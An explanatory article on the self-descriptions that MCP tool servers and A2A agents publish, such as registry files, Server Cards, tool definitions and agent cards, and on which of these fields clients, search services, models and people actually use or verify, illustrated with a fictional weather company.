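# What MCP servers and A2A agents declare about themselves, and which declarations are used or checked

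## What do tool servers and agents publish about themselves, and who reads it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards for connecting AI systems to outside software. MCP connects an AI application, such as a chat program or a coding agent, to programs that offer it tools, such as a database query, a calendar or a weather lookup. A2A connects AI agents to each other, so that one can give another a task and collect the result. Both standards require the server or agent to describe itself. An MCP server returns a list of its tools, with a name, a description and a set of parameters for each. An A2A agent has an agent card, a single document that holds its name, skills, network addresses and login method. The person or organisation that offers the server or agent (the publisher) writes these descriptions and has an interest in how they read.

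### Who started the protocols and who runs them

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024 with the announcement *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Mike Krieger, Anthropic's product chief, said in a press release from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in 2025 that MCP had started as an internal project. The AAIF is a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic co-founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block in December 2025 and gave it MCP the same day.

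Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it on that year, on 23 June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and on 17 August 2026 the project joined MCP in the AAIF, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

The foundation has a Governing Board for strategy and budget and a Technical Committee that approves projects, according to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*. MCP's own maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final word and can veto the six core maintainers, and any change to the specification requires a written proposal. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, these seats belong to individuals and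 no company can reserve one. Employers are still relevant, since Delimarsky works at Anthropic, according to a maintainer update from the Model Context Protocol (2026). By contrast, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, before the move to the AAIF, gives one steering committee seat to each of eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM.

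MCP appears to be much more widely used than A2A. When MCP's current version came out on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries. Downloads include automated builds, so they measure activity, not the number of people using MCP. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and it has some large deployments. Huawei, for example, uses it between its phone assistant Celia and the agents inside apps. But Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted only 5 users among 22 AI firms. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends the protocol but concedes that it "continues to have low usage", even though Microsoft, Google and LangChain all support it in their agent-building frameworks.

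### Tool servers and remote agents

A tool does one defined thing. The caller supplies inputs in a prescribed form, gets a result back, and has to plan any job that takes several steps. A remote agent accepts a task and decides how to carry it out. It may take hours, ask the caller a question, or call its own tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) calls such an agent opaque, meaning that the client receives a card, a task number and status reports but never sees the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

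*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) distinguishes MCP servers from A2A agents by the interaction rather than the kind of program, and notes that one system may offer both interfaces. A simple A2A skill could even appear as an MCP tool.

Harbour Weather is a fictional company that sells forecasts and owns the domain harbourweather.example. Its MCP server offers one tool, `get_forecast`, which takes a place and a number of days and returns temperatures and chances of rain. Its A2A agent, the Event Weather Adviser, uses the same weather data to answer requests such as "We have a garden wedding in Bristol on Saturday. Should we hire a tent?" The adviser might ask what time the ceremony starts, compare several forecasts and send a revised answer on Friday.

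Here is how Harbour Weather might describe its tool, on the pattern of an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "title": "Weather forecast",
  "description": "Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string", "description": "City name or postcode" },
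      "days": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, plain text that labels every value so that both programs and people can read it. The part under `inputSchema` is a schema, a formal description of the structure that data must have. This schema requires a location as text and optionally accepts a whole number of days.

### One request, from question to answer

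Suppose someone asks a chat program whether to take an umbrella to Bristol tomorrow. The chat program is the host. It holds the conversation, passes material to a language model and enforces any permissions the person has set.

Before asking the question, the person has to find Harbour Weather's server, perhaps in a marketplace inside the host. The marketplace may have taken its entry from a registry, a service that stores self-descriptions and lets software look them up. MCP has an official registry, still in preview, where publishers deposit a file called `server.json` that gives the server's name and where to get or reach it. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry is meant for marketplaces and other aggregators, which might copy new entries once an hour. Hosts are supposed to query those aggregators rather than the official registry. The person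 reads the marketplace entry and approves the installation.

The host then creates a client, the piece of software that talks to the server on its behalf. Each client deals with exactly one server, so a host with ten servers runs ten clients, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lays out. From here the sequence follows the official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026):

1. The client may send a discovery request, to which the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. Client code reads this reply. Every server must be able to answer, but the client can skip the step. (Older guides describe a compulsory opening handshake, which the July 2026 version abolished.)
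2. The client asks for the list of tools and gets back the definition of `get_forecast`. The host merges it with the definitions from its other servers into one collection that the model can draw on.
3. The person asks about the umbrella. The model gets the question along with the tool definitions, picks `get_forecast` and fills in the arguments, here "Bristol" and 1. This is the point at which the wording of the tool's description matters most, because the model may have little else to go on.
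4. The host intercepts the call before it leaves. It may show the call to the person and ask for permission.
5. The client sends the call, the server returns the forecast, and the host passes the forecast to the model, which writes the answer.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without the person naming them. It also says that a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. In a technical standard, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, so the specification still permits a host that never asks the person before a call.

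In this exchange, Harbour Weather's server receives only a city and a number, which reveal little about the person. The protocol is designed to keep the full conversation with the host, and servers are not supposed to be able to inspect one another.

The wedding question goes through A2A instead, where the client can be an ordinary application or another agent, according to A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts in A2A*. The client first fetches the agent card, most simply from `https://harbourweather.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. This is a well-known address, meaning that the path is the same on every domain, so a client that knows only the domain can find the card. A registry can also supply the card, or a developer can put its location in the client's settings. The client goes through the card's list of connection methods and uses the first one it supports. If several agents are available,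 a routing agent compares their skills to choose one. The client then sends the question about the tent. The adviser may answer at once or open a task, and it may well call `get_forecast` over MCP as it works, but the client can't see that call.

A client can read an agent card before exchanging any messages with the agent, but the MCP tool definitions in this example come from the running server, after the person has approved the installation.

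### The four readers

Four kinds of reader have now turned up, and each sees a different part of what Harbour Weather published.

| Reader | What it reads for the MCP server | What it reads for the A2A agent | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | Address or package, protocol versions, input schema | Connection methods, login requirements | How to connect and how to format a request |
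| Search service | Registry entry | Agent card, or a shortened copy | Whether the service turns up in a search |
| Language model | Tool name, description, input schema | Skills, if the host or routing agent supplies them | Which tool or agent to use, and with what input |
| Person approving the installation | Marketplace entry, display names, permission prompts | Whatever the application shows from the card | Whether to allow it at all |

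The formats partly separate what programs read from what people read. According to the documentation in MCP's official Python library, `name` is for program logic and `title` is for people, so the client uses `get_forecast` while the person sees "Weather forecast".

Search services are the most varied of the four. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards), distinguishes discovery before a task, when an agent reads a local file or a well-known address at startup, from discovery during a task, when the agent queries a search source because a new need arises. A2A prescribes no single global registry, so each catalogue operator can choose what to keep. One Google Cloud interface, described on the reference page *AgentCard*, stores what Google calls a "trimmed version" of the card, with five top-level fields: name, description, connection methods,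 version and skills. If Harbour Weather listed its login requirements and cryptographically signed its card, a program that used only Google's record would find no top-level field for the requirements or the signature.

The person who clicks "install" approves the server based on its marketplace entry, but the model later acts on the tool definitions, which are a separate text. Nothing in the sequence above compares the two. The tool list may also change over time or vary with the caller's permissions. A host can narrow the gap between what the person sees and what the model uses by showing which tools it exposes to the model, which the specification recommends but does not require.

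### Declared, used and checked

A field is *declared* when the publisher has filled it in, *used* when a client, search service, model or person acts on it, and *checked* when someone other than the publisher has compared it with the facts. These are separate properties, so a field that every client relies on may never have been checked.

Behaviour hints are an example of declarations that hosts can use without checking. An MCP server can attach a hint that a tool only reads data. If the host trusts the server, it might then run the tool without asking the user, as a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) describes. The specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can therefore skip a safety prompt because it trusts the server in general, without any test of the tool.

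A program can check that a document has the right form without checking whether its contents are true. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, by the API directory APIs.io, found 421 providers serving an agent card at the well-known address, and graded only 258 of them, about 61%, as conforming to version 1.0 of the specification. Those grades don't show whether an agent has the skills its card lists.

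The official MCP Registry checks that publishers control the names they publish under. To publish as `example.harbourweather/forecast`, Harbour Weather must first prove that it controls the domain harbourweather.example. This gives a buyer some confidence that the entry came from whoever controls the domain. The registry enforces length limits and formatting rules for free-text fields, and its maintainers can remove spam or malicious entries by hand. It leaves scanning of the server's code to the package services that host it and to downstream marketplaces. The registry also doesn't check whether `get_forecast` really looks seven days ahead, though the model uses that claim every time it chooses a tool.

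## What does an MCP server declare, and in which document?

An MCP server's declarations about itself are spread across several documents. Harbour Weather could write four: a file for the registry, a Server Card on the web, a reply to the discovery request, and a list of tools. They overlap a good deal. The server's version number can appear in the first three, but the definition of `get_forecast` appears only in the list of tools.

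| Document | Where a client gets it | What it is mainly for | Does it list tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `server.json` | A registry or marketplace | Installing the server or finding its address | No |
| Server Card | A web address, no connection needed | Learning about a remote server in advance | No, though some people want it to |
| `server/discover` reply | The running server | Choosing a protocol version, learning which features exist | No |
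| `tools/list` reply | The running server | Giving the model its tools | Yes |

### The registry file, server.json

The `server.json` file that a publisher submits to the MCP Registry contains only metadata. The software stays wherever the publisher put it, for instance on npm, the main public repository of JavaScript packages.

Suppose Harbour Weather offers its server in two forms: a package that customers run on their own computers, and a hosted version that they reach over the internet. Its file might look like this:

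```json
{
  "name": "example.harbourweather/forecast",
  "title": "Harbour Weather",
  "description": "Weather forecasts for any place, up to seven days ahead",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "repository": {
    "url": "https://github.com/harbourweather/forecast-mcp",
    "source": "github"
  },
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@harbourweather/forecast-mcp",
      "version": "1.4.0",
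      "transport": { "type": "stdio" },
      "packageArguments": [
        { "type": "named", "name": "--units", "default": "metric" }
      ],
      "environmentVariables": [
        { "name": "HARBOUR_API_KEY", "isRequired": true, "isSecret": true }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "remotes": [
    {
      "type": "streamable-http",
      "url": "https://mcp.harbourweather.example/mcp"
    }
  ]
}
```

Programs use the `name` and people read the `title`, as in a tool definition. The first part of the name is the namespace, which ties the entry to a domain or GitHub account. The registry limits the `description` to 100 characters, so a publisher has about one sentence to explain the server. The `version` must be exact, and the registry rejects ranges such as `^1.4.0`.

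The `repository` field points to the source code, so a cautious buyer can read it. The field may also include the hosting service's internal ID for the repository, which would change if someone deleted the repository and another person later created one under the same name. Nothing in the file proves that Harbour Weather built the npm package from the code in that repository.

Each entry in `packages` is much like a set of installation instructions. `registryType` gives the package's source, which can be npm, PyPI for Python, NuGet for .NET, a container registry for Docker-style images, or a direct download of an MCPB file (a bundle format made for MCP servers). `identifier` and `version` specify the package. `transport` describes how the client will exchange messages with the running program, here through its input and output. Package arguments go on the command line, and environment variables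 are settings that the host passes to the program at startup. `isSecret` means the host should treat the key like a password.

A host can use this entry to prompt the person for a Harbour Weather key and then run `npx @harbourweather/forecast-mcp@1.4.0 --units metric`, where `npx` is npm's tool for fetching and running a package. These fields matter because a host that follows them runs a stranger's code on the person's machine.

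A package entry can also include `fileSha256`, a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. MCPB bundles must have one, and for other packages it is optional. The client computes the hash of the file it downloaded and compares it with the declared one, which it can do without anyone's help. A match shows only that the download is the file the publisher described, not that the file is safe.

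Each entry in `remotes` gives an address and a transport. It may also list headers that the client has to send, such as an access key, or give an address template with blanks for values such as a customer's region. A file may have packages, remotes or both.

Publishers can attach further data of their own under `_meta`, in a section that the registry reserves for them and caps at 4 kilobytes. Harbour Weather could record there which build system produced the release. The registry ignores anything they put elsewhere in `_meta`, which stops a publisher from forging the registry's own entries. Those entries come with the file when a client looks it up:

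```json
{
  "io.modelcontextprotocol.registry/official": {
    "status": "active",
    "publishedAt": "2026-09-14T09:30:00Z",
    "isLatest": true
  }
}
```

The status can be `active`, `deprecated` or `deleted`. A marketplace that copies the registry needs this field to drop servers that the registry's maintainers have removed. An `active` status doesn't mean that the server is good, or even that it is running.

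### The Server Card

`server.json` only helps with servers whose publishers have submitted one to a registry. For other servers, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* said in March 2026 that there was "no standard way" for a registry or crawler to learn what a server did without connecting to it. The project's solution is the Server Card, a small JSON file that the publisher hosts and anyone can fetch with an ordinary web request.

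```json
{
  "$schema": "https://static.modelcontextprotocol.io/schemas/v1/server-card.schema.json",
  "name": "example.harbourweather/forecast",
  "title": "Harbour Weather",
  "description": "Weather forecasts for any place, up to seven days ahead",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "remotes": [
    {
      "type": "streamable-http",
      "url": "https://mcp.harbourweather.example/mcp",
      "supportedProtocolVersions": ["2026-07-28"]
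    }
  ]
}
```

Most of a Server Card is deliberately copied from the registry's `server.json` format, without the packages. Under its charter, the Model Context Protocol working group on Server Cards aims for a format as close as possible to a subset of `server.json`. In the June 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, the card is an exact subset of `server.json`, which adds locally runnable packages. A card may also have icons, a website address, a repository link and a `_meta` section.

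The list of protocol versions is the part that client code can use most directly, because servers on the July 2026 version expect different messages from older ones. Tiwari (2026), in *MCP Server Cards*, calls it the field to get right and reports that the commonest failure is a server that claims two versions and supports one. (Tiwari's sample card has the list at the top level, while the project's June description puts it with each remote address.)

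A card is public, so it must not contain secrets. Lumar makes a tool that scans websites for features that AI agents can use. The tool's documentation, *MCP server card*, rates a password or key left in a card as a high-severity fault. Lumar also tests whether the advertised address answers as an MCP server or returns an ordinary web page. Lumar says that most of its checks on the card itself are not required by any specification.

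### How the card's address kept moving

Server Cards were first proposed in SEP-1649. A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is a formal written proposal for a substantial change to MCP. Its successor, SEP-2127, dates from 21 January 2026, and in the spring the Model Context Protocol working group still listed it as a draft with a target date of 3 April. On 26 May, after that date had passed, *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* proposed code for MCP's official Python library that would publish and read cards (dsp-ant, 2026). dsp-ant is the GitHub account of the lead maintainer David Soria Parra.

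Meanwhile, other people had begun to write guides and build on the proposal, but they disagreed about where a card should go. Is It Agent Ready, another website scanner, gave instructions in *Implement MCP Server Card*, and Tiwari also gave instructions. Soden based a draft internet standard for online shopping on the earlier proposal. Lumar's documentation followed SEP-2127 itself, and Lumar reported in August that this draft now explicitly rejected well-known addresses.

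| Date (2026) | Source | Address of the card |
|---|---|---|
| April | Is It Agent Ready | `/.well-known/mcp/server-card.json` |
| May | dsp-ant | `/.well-known/mcp/server-card` |
| June | Model Context Protocol | `/.well-known/mcp/server-card` |
| June | Soden, citing SEP-1649 | `/.well-known/mcp.json` |
| August | Lumar | the server's own address plus `/server-card` |
| September | Tiwari | `/.well-known/mcp/server-cards.json` |
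| November | Lumar | the server's own address plus `/server-card`, with others permitted |

The card's contents also changed. Is It Agent Ready told publishers to include a `serverInfo` block, an `endpoint` and a list of capabilities. A program written for the later format would look for `name` and `remotes`, which a card that followed that guide would lack, so the program may not be able to use the card.

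The Model Context Protocol project's index of proposals now marks SEP-2127 as Final, and the project's *MCP Extensions* lists Server Cards among the official extensions, which are optional additions to the core protocol. Lumar dates the final text to 6 October 2026 and the extension's Beta stage to 27 October. The accepted text reserves the address next to the server, which for Harbour Weather is `https://mcp.harbourweather.example/mcp/server-card`, but also allows publishers to use other addresses. Lumar now describes well-known addresses as considered but not recommended, which is milder than the rejection it reported in August.

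The proposal is Final because its review is finished, but the format it created is still in Beta. The project's rules let the maintainers of a Beta extension make breaking changes, though they should do so rarely and announce them first. To become Stable, the extension needs a client and a server that were built independently and work together, as well as a conformance test scenario. Extensions are off until a developer turns them on, and the official software libraries don't have to support them.

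With the reserved address, a client has to know the server's address before it can work out the card's, whereas with a well-known path it would need only the domain name. In the discussion under dsp-ant's code, a contributor, SamMorrowDrums, gave the example of GitHub, whose MCP server runs at api.githubcopilot.com but whose card would belong on github.com, where people would think to look. The AI Catalog, a separate format that provides a general index of AI-related files, may fill this gap. In an example from the AAIF, one catalog entry gives the address of a weather service's Server Card.

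It is hard to tell whether anyone reads these cards. Lumar knew of no published measurement of how many exist, although MCP itself is in production at companies such as GitHub, Stripe and Atlassian. In November, Lumar's scanner still checked well-known paths, so it could miss a card that Harbour Weather had put only at the reserved address.

### What server/discover returns

From here on, the declarations come from the running server. `server/discover` is the discovery request from the umbrella example. It arrived with the July 2026 version of MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Harbour Weather's server might send back this result:

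```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
  "capabilities": { "tools": {} },
  "instructions": "Ask for a place name if the user has not given one.",
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "cacheScope": "public",
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
      "name": "harbour-forecast",
      "version": "1.4.0"
    }
  }
}
```

The reply does not include a tool list. Under `capabilities`, the entry `"tools": {}` means that the server offers tools, but it doesn't identify them. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the specification page for this request, shows no field for a tool list in either its example or its list of the reply's contents. Model Context Protocol's documentation for its official Ruby library, also titled *Discovery*, agrees with the specification. Some secondary accounts get this wrong. AgentReady's *MCP 2026 Migration Guide* states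 that the reply includes "the full tool list" and prints sample code that puts one there. A server built on that sample would send its tools where a standard client has no reason to look, and the client would still have to request the list separately.

This one reply shows whether a server offers tools, prompts (ready-made templates) and resources (files and other data), but it doesn't list the individual tools. According to the specification, a client can use the reply to show what a server supports without sending a separate request for each category. To show the individual tools, the client still has to request them.

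Client code should pick one of the versions in `supportedVersions` for its later requests. The optional `instructions` field is free text for the language model about how to use the server well.

`serverInfo` gives the name and version of the server software for display, logging and debugging. The server reports both itself, and the protocol doesn't verify them. Under the specification, clients SHOULD NOT change their behaviour because of `serverInfo` or rely on it for security decisions, so a host shouldn't skip a permission prompt because a server gives its name as "GitHub". The name in `serverInfo` doesn't have to match the name in the registry, and in this example, where the registry name is `example.harbourweather/forecast`, it doesn't.

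Harbour Weather's version number now appears in four places: at the top of `server.json`, in the package entry, in the Server Card and in `serverInfo`. If someone forgets to update one of them, no step in the protocol would catch the mismatch.

### What a tool definition contains

The reply to `tools/list` is where `get_forecast` finally appears in full. The version below adds some optional parts to the definition shown earlier:

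```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "get_forecast",
      "title": "Weather forecast",
      "description": "Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "location": { "type": "string" },
          "days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 7 }
        },
        "required": ["location"]
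      },
      "outputSchema": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "high": { "type": "number", "description": "Celsius" },
            "rainChance": { "type": "number" }
          },
          "required": ["high", "rainChance"]
        }
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
    }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
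}
```

**Name.** The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names be case-sensitive and have 1 to 128 characters, drawn from unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. These rules are marked SHOULD rather than MUST, so a tool called "get forecast!" goes against the recommendations but doesn't break the protocol. Names should also be unique, but only within one server. If a second installed weather server also offers `get_forecast`, the host has to tell the two apart, for example by prefixing each name. It shouldn't take the prefix from `serverInfo`, because two servers can report the same name there too.

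**Title, icons and description.** All three are optional, and the title and icons are for display. The specification calls the description "human-readable", though its most important reader is the model. Lumar still flags tools without a description, on the grounds that an agent can see such a tool but can't tell when to call it.

Every tool must have an **input schema**, even if it takes no parameters. The schema is written in JSON Schema, a widely used language for describing data, and follows the 2020-12 edition unless the server names another. This version of Harbour Weather's definition adds `minimum` and `maximum`. Before, the seven-day limit appeared only in the English description, where a model might overlook it. Now a program can reject a request for ten days before it is sent, though the server must still validate the input it receives.

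The optional **output schema** describes the structure of the result. A server that declares one MUST return structured results that fit it, and clients SHOULD check that they do. This check can detect that a forecast lacks a required chance-of-rain field, but not that the forecast is wrong.

**Annotations.** These are the behaviour hints, here a claim that the tool only reads data.

A parameter can also have an `x-mcp-header` mark, which makes the client copy the parameter's value into a header of the web request, where network equipment can read it without opening the message. If Harbour Weather marked `location` with the label `Location`, a question about Bristol would go out with the header `Mcp-Param-Location: Bristol`, and the company could send requests about British places to a British data centre. Servers shouldn't mark passwords or personal data this way.

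If a tool's `x-mcp-header` breaks the format rules, a client that connects over HTTP MUST drop that tool from the list and keep the rest. A typing error in this optional field can therefore remove a tool from the list, while a false description has no such effect.

### How long a tool list stays fresh

Since July 2026, every tool list must include `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat its copy as fresh. Harbour Weather sets it to 300,000 (five minutes) for its tool list and 3,600,000 (one hour) for its discovery reply. `cacheScope` controls who may keep a copy. `public` allows shared systems between the client and server to store the list and serve it to others, and `private` doesn't.

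The choice matters when customers with different permissions see different tools. If Harbour Weather sold a marine forecast that only paying customers could use, it would want to mark the list `private`, because a shared cache might otherwise give one customer's list to another. The list must not vary between connections for the same caller. In earlier versions it could, which would have made caching unreliable.

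A server whose capabilities include `listChanged` SHOULD also notify clients when its tools change, but only the clients that have opened a channel for such messages. Other clients find out when they next fetch the list. Under the specification, servers should also return tools in the same order each time. One reason is to reduce cost, since the list goes into the model's prompt and AI providers can reuse earlier work when a prompt begins exactly as a previous one did.

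The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, proposes support for ETags, short version labels that let a client check whether anything has changed since its last copy. The maintainers also want "progressive discovery", in which a client learns about tools as it needs them instead of loading the whole catalogue first. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers describe the roadmap as current thinking rather than a commitment.

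### Should a Server Card list the tools?

Early cards listed the server's tools, and sysdesign-wiki reproduces one with a `search` tool and its full input schema. It explains that an agent could read the card and decide whether it needed the tool before connecting. Otherwise, the agent had to open a session and log in to every candidate server to see what each one did.

Catalogue operators have a stronger version of this argument, which two architects at the software company SAP, Gadamsetti and Wennemers (2026), presented at a conference in Amsterdam on 18 September. Registries and gateways (systems that control an organisation's traffic to its tools) may need to compare thousands of servers, and they can't start and query each one. For ordinary programming interfaces, SAP has Open Resource Discovery, in which every service publishes a static description and aggregators collect them. Gadamsetti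 and Wennemers wanted the same for MCP, with tools, prompts and resources all in the card, and had contributed their design to the discussion of SEP-2127.

The argument against listing tools in the card is that a static list goes out of date. Tiwari points out that a server's tools can depend on the caller's permissions, the customer's configuration, which features the publisher has switched on, and which release is running. In Tiwari's view, a card that lists eleven tools when the server offers seven is worse than no card.

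The opponents of listing tools in the card appear to have won. The project's June description leaves tools out "intentionally", and Tiwari attributes that decision to community feedback. Lumar's sample card from November, after the final text, also has no tools, and Lumar's scanner reads tool names from the running server.

For Harbour Weather, it makes little difference whether the card includes the tool list, because the company has one tool, shows it to everyone, and could generate the card automatically with each release. The objection to including the list is much stronger for a business service whose tools depend on who is logged in, because one public file can't be correct for every customer, however often the publisher updates it.

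The July 2026 changes also weakened part of the argument for Server Cards. With the handshake and sessions gone, a client can get a public remote server's tools in a single request and cache them for as long as `ttlMs` allows, which is not much more work than fetching a card. But a catalogue still can't get the tools this way if it has no login for the server, or if the server exists only as a package that has to be installed and started first. A Server Card wouldn't help with the package either, since cards describe only remote servers.

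Because the card doesn't list tools, a client that has not yet connected has little information for judging a server. For Harbour Weather, the client has a name, an address and one sentence about forecasts up to seven days ahead.

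## What does an A2A agent card declare?

A client can learn much more about an A2A agent before connecting to it, because the agent card also covers login methods, optional features and skills. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent to make a card available. It defines 14 top-level fields for the card, eight of which are required.

Harbour Weather's card for the Event Weather Adviser might look like this:

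```json
{
  "name": "Event Weather Adviser",
  "description": "Advises on the weather for outdoor events, up to seven days ahead",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Harbour Weather",
    "url": "https://harbourweather.example"
  },
  "documentationUrl": "https://harbourweather.example/docs/adviser",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.harbourweather.example/a2a",
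      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extendedAgentCard": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-Harbour-Key" }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "event-advice",
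      "name": "Outdoor event advice",
      "description": "Assesses rain, wind and heat for an event and advises on tents and timing",
      "tags": ["weather", "events", "planning"],
      "examples": ["We have a garden wedding in Bristol on Saturday. Should we hire a tent?"],
      "outputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"]
    }
  ]
}
```

### The fields

| Field | Required? | What the publisher declares |
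|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | A name for people to read |
| `description` | Yes | The agent's purpose, for people and other agents |
| `version` | Yes | The version of the agent |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Where and how to reach the agent, in order of preference |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Which optional protocol features the agent supports |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | Media types the agent accepts |
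| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Media types the agent returns |
| `skills` | Yes | The kinds of task the agent takes on |
| `provider` | No | The organisation behind the agent, and its website |
| `documentationUrl` | No | A link to further documentation |
| `iconUrl` | No | A link to an icon |
| `securitySchemes` | No | The login methods the agent understands |
| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those methods a client has to use |
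| `signatures` | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card |

Clients should reject a card that lacks a required field. A required list must have at least one entry, so every agent has to advertise at least one skill. The required `capabilities` object has only optional fields, so an agent with no optional features can set it to `{}`.

The `provider` field is optional, so a card that doesn't name an organisation is still valid. A publisher who includes the field must give both the organisation's name and a web address.

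The card has two kinds of version number. `2.1.0` is Harbour Weather's own version number for its adviser, and the `1.0` next to the address is the version of A2A that the address supports. The A2A version should have only two parts, so `1.0.0` would be wrong. If an agent supports several A2A versions or message formats, its card can list several interfaces.

The same fields may appear under slightly different names. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, for example, has `supported_interfaces` instead of `supportedInterfaces`. The authoritative definition of the card is written in Protocol Buffers, a language for describing data that by convention puts underscores between the words in field names. JSON cards must use camel case, as in `supportedInterfaces`.

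The security fields do separate jobs. `securitySchemes` describes login methods, while `securityRequirements` makes them compulsory. The adviser takes questions from anyone, so Harbour Weather describes a customer key but doesn't require it. (Customers need the key for the extended card, described below.)

The A2A Project's sample card still uses `security`, the old name for `securityRequirements`. Clients should ignore fields they don't recognise, so if a publisher copies the sample, a client that supports only the new name could miss the login requirement until the agent refuses a request.

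Mistakes like this seem common. Ghumare recommends testing a new agent with the A2A Inspector, a web tool that checks the card and shows the raw messages, because the first bug is "almost always in the card, not the code".

### What a skill contains

A skill must have an `id`, a `name`, a `description` and a list of `tags`, which are keywords such as "weather". It may also have example requests and its own input modes, output modes and login requirements. The A2A Project calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" and defines it as a set of behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at".

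A client can't call a skill the way it calls a tool. To use `get_forecast`, the client sends the tool's name and arguments, but a standard A2A request has no field for a skill's `id`. The client sends the wedding question to the agent's address, and the adviser infers what kind of help the person wants. The specification is a little confusing on this point, because one of its error descriptions refers to "the specific skill being invoked". Harbour Weather could define a field for the `id` in the request's free-form metadata, but only clients written for Harbour Weather would use it.

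So a skill's text matters most before the client sends anything, when a person or a routing agent is choosing which agent to ask. Ghumare describes the `examples` list as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The wedding question in Harbour Weather's card is a good example by that standard, because it resembles what a customer would ask.

A skill's modes replace the agent's defaults rather than adding to them. The adviser normally returns plain text but can also produce a PDF for event advice, so Harbour Weather has to include both `text/plain` and `application/pdf` in that skill's `outputModes`. If it listed only `application/pdf`, the card would declare that event advice never comes as plain text.

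Overrides are easy to get wrong. The specification's sample card describes a route-planning agent that accepts JSON and plain text by default. One of its skills, which draws custom maps, overrides that default and lists only JSON. But both of the skill's example requests are ordinary English sentences, such as a request for a map of a road trip. If a client sent one of them as plain text, the agent could return a `ContentTypeNotSupportedError` because the skill doesn't list that format.

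### Why a skill has no parameter schema

The card describes in English what the adviser does, and gives the input format only as a media type. The adviser's skill has no equivalent of the input schema for `get_forecast`, which requires `location` and limits the value of `days`.

This follows from treating agents as opaque. The agent plans the work itself, and it may not be able to determine what information it needs until it has read the request. The adviser might need the time of the ceremony for a wedding, or the height of the kites for a kite festival. A schema that covered every kind of event would be long, and most callers would leave most of it blank.

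An A2A agent can instead ask for missing details by putting the task into the `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` state and sending a question back. In one of the A2A Project's examples, the client writes "Book me a flight" and the agent asks where the flight should leave from and where it should go. An MCP tool for booking flights would have listed both places as required parameters, so the host could have asked the user for them before calling the tool.

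The extra exchange is a minor inconvenience when someone is at the keyboard, but a bigger problem when a program sends the request overnight and nobody is there to answer.

The caller loses other things too:

- **Checking a request in advance.** The seven-day limit appears only in the card's English description. If a client asks about a wedding three weeks away, no schema will stop the request. The adviser may refuse the task, or it may give advice that it has no forecast to support.
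- **Knowing the form of the answer.** An MCP tool with an output schema has to return data that fits it. The adviser might reply "Yes, hire a tent" or send four paragraphs about wind. An application that needs a yes or no will probably have to use a language model to extract it.
- **Comparing agents mechanically.** A2A has no shared vocabulary for skills. One company can tag its agent "weather" and another can tag a similar agent "meteorology". As Ghumare points out, matching a task to an agent therefore takes either a model or a routing table that the developer writes.

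Publishers can tell callers more about how to structure a request. In the specification's sample card, one of the route planner's `examples` is a piece of JSON with an origin, a destination and a preference to avoid ferries. A developer could copy its structure, but the example doesn't show which parts are required or what other preferences exist. The page at `documentationUrl` can explain this, though A2A doesn't prescribe a format for the page.

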